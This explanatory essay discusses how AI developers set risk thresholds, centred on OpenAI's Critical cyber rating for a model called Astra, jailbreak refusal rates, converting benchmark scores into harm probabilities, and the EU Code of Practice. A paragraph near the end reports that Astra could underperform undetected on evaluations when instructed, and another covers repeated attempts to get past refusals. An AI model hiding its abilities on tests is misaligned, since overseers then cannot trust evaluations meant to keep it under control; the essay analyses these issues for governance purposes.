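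On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark for exploiting known software flaws. Because it might have seen some of those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent ones, on which Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In expert-led assessments, Astra also found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute later judged that its own December network test supported the Critical rating.

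The announcement gives strong evidence of Astra's skill, but it does not estimate how many people would misuse the model, how much damage they would do or how quickly defenders would repair the flaws it could find. OpenAI dealt with those uncertainties by limiting access. It planned to offer the most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to more people doing defensive work, and it trained the public model to refuse harmful requests.

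In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around these refusals, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But an attacker can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of working, ten attempts would give a 59% chance of at least one success. The real figure could be much lower, because the test requests were unusually difficult to refuse and the public version has additional protections. It could also be higher for an attacker who learns from each failure. The number of attempts per attacker therefore matters even when a developer is measuring its own safeguards.

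The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI announced on the same day that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were sufficient for release, so the rating did not lead to a new halt. The earlier suspicion had slowed development more than the rating did. OpenAI released Astra two days after the announcement, along with the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

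OpenAI had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on August 18 it was still promising a revision. By the end of September, it was working on another framework, described in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, for structured arguments that a training run is safe enough to continue. Such an argument could state assumptions about attackers and defenses explicitly, though OpenAI's early guidelines focus more on training and the model's own behavior than on misuse by outsiders.

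### Whether benchmark scores can be mapped to harm

To derive a capability threshold from a risk threshold, a developer must convert test results into probabilities. Murray and colleagues think experts can do this. In their pilot study in early 2025, specialists used results from the hacking benchmark Cybench to estimate a cyberattack's chances of success. The researchers found the approach promising but in need of improvement. SaferAI's later risk models use a more developed version of this approach.

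In their 2025 recommendations on intolerable risk, Raman and colleagues emphasize the limits of relying on capability tests alone. According to Jackson and colleagues' summary of that work, a threshold that others can verify has to account for a range of threats and their possible effects. Jackson and colleagues propose using Bayesian networks to do this.

The two groups disagree less than they might seem to. Neither treats a benchmark score as a measure of harm, and both ultimately want numbers. Raman later co-wrote the September 2026 workshop paper on risk modeling with Murray. The groups still disagree about how much a benchmark can contribute when converting its scores into a probability depends on expert judgment, and about whether that probability is good enough to support a decision.

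A biology study shows why the conversion needs care. CSIS cites the study, in which non-experts using an advanced model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol, compared with people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so this is less than a 4.7-fold increase in probability. If 10% succeeded without the model, about 34% would succeed with it. If half succeeded without it, about 82% would succeed with it, which is less than double. Writing a feasible protocol is also different from carrying it out, and the 2025 laboratory trial had a null result.

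Even a good mapping from test scores to harm can stop working, as the forecasts tied to the virology test did once a model had passed it. When a model gets a perfect score, the test also can't measure how much further its ability extends. The mapping therefore needs regular revision, even if the outside factors haven't changed.

A model might also conceal what it can do. According to the system card, Astra could underperform without detection when OpenAI instructed it to. This doesn't show that Astra underperformed in its real tests, where its scores were high enough to earn the Critical rating. But a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence of safety than the same score from a model without it. OpenAI's framework therefore recommends either a testing method that overcomes the problem or a cautious upper estimate of the model's true ability.

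A benchmark can still be useful without a precise conversion. OpenAI uses automated tests with preset scores to signal that a model may have reached a threshold, after which a group of its leaders can order slower and more realistic studies. For this purpose, the score only has to be good at catching dangerous models, and a false alarm wastes some time and money. But a dangerous model that scores below the preset level may never be studied more closely.

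### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The European Union's Code of Practice helps developers of the most advanced AI models comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it agree to model and estimate systemic risks, which are large-scale dangers to society. According to Jackson and colleagues, Measure 3.3 of the Code calls for "state of the art" risk modeling but does not define the term.

Specialists don't agree on the state of the art in modeling AI risk. Methods include a short chain of three probabilities, a table of broad bands, and a Bayesian network with expert estimates for every step, and they can give very different impressions of the same model. Two companies could both believe they were following the Code even if one left out the attempt rate. California's law on advanced AI and the commitments that 16 companies made at the 2024 summit in Seoul are similarly vague about methods.

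The vagueness has an advantage, since a method that regulators fixed in 2025 might already be out of date. The Code can also require developers to do more than measure capabilities, since a capability score is not a risk model. As Koessler and colleagues point out, the AI Act requires measures for managing these risks to take into account their severity and probability.

In May, OpenAI (2026) responded to the new requirements with a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices align with the Code and with California's law. Its approach is still based on the Preparedness Framework, which sets capability thresholds. Regulators will therefore have to judge risk analyses built around those thresholds without an agreed standard for the modeling. Jackson and colleagues recommend independent evaluation and a system that gives regulators and outside experts access to more of a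 company's analysis than the public sees. Outsiders could then check the assumptions about attackers and defenses even when publishing them would be dangerous.
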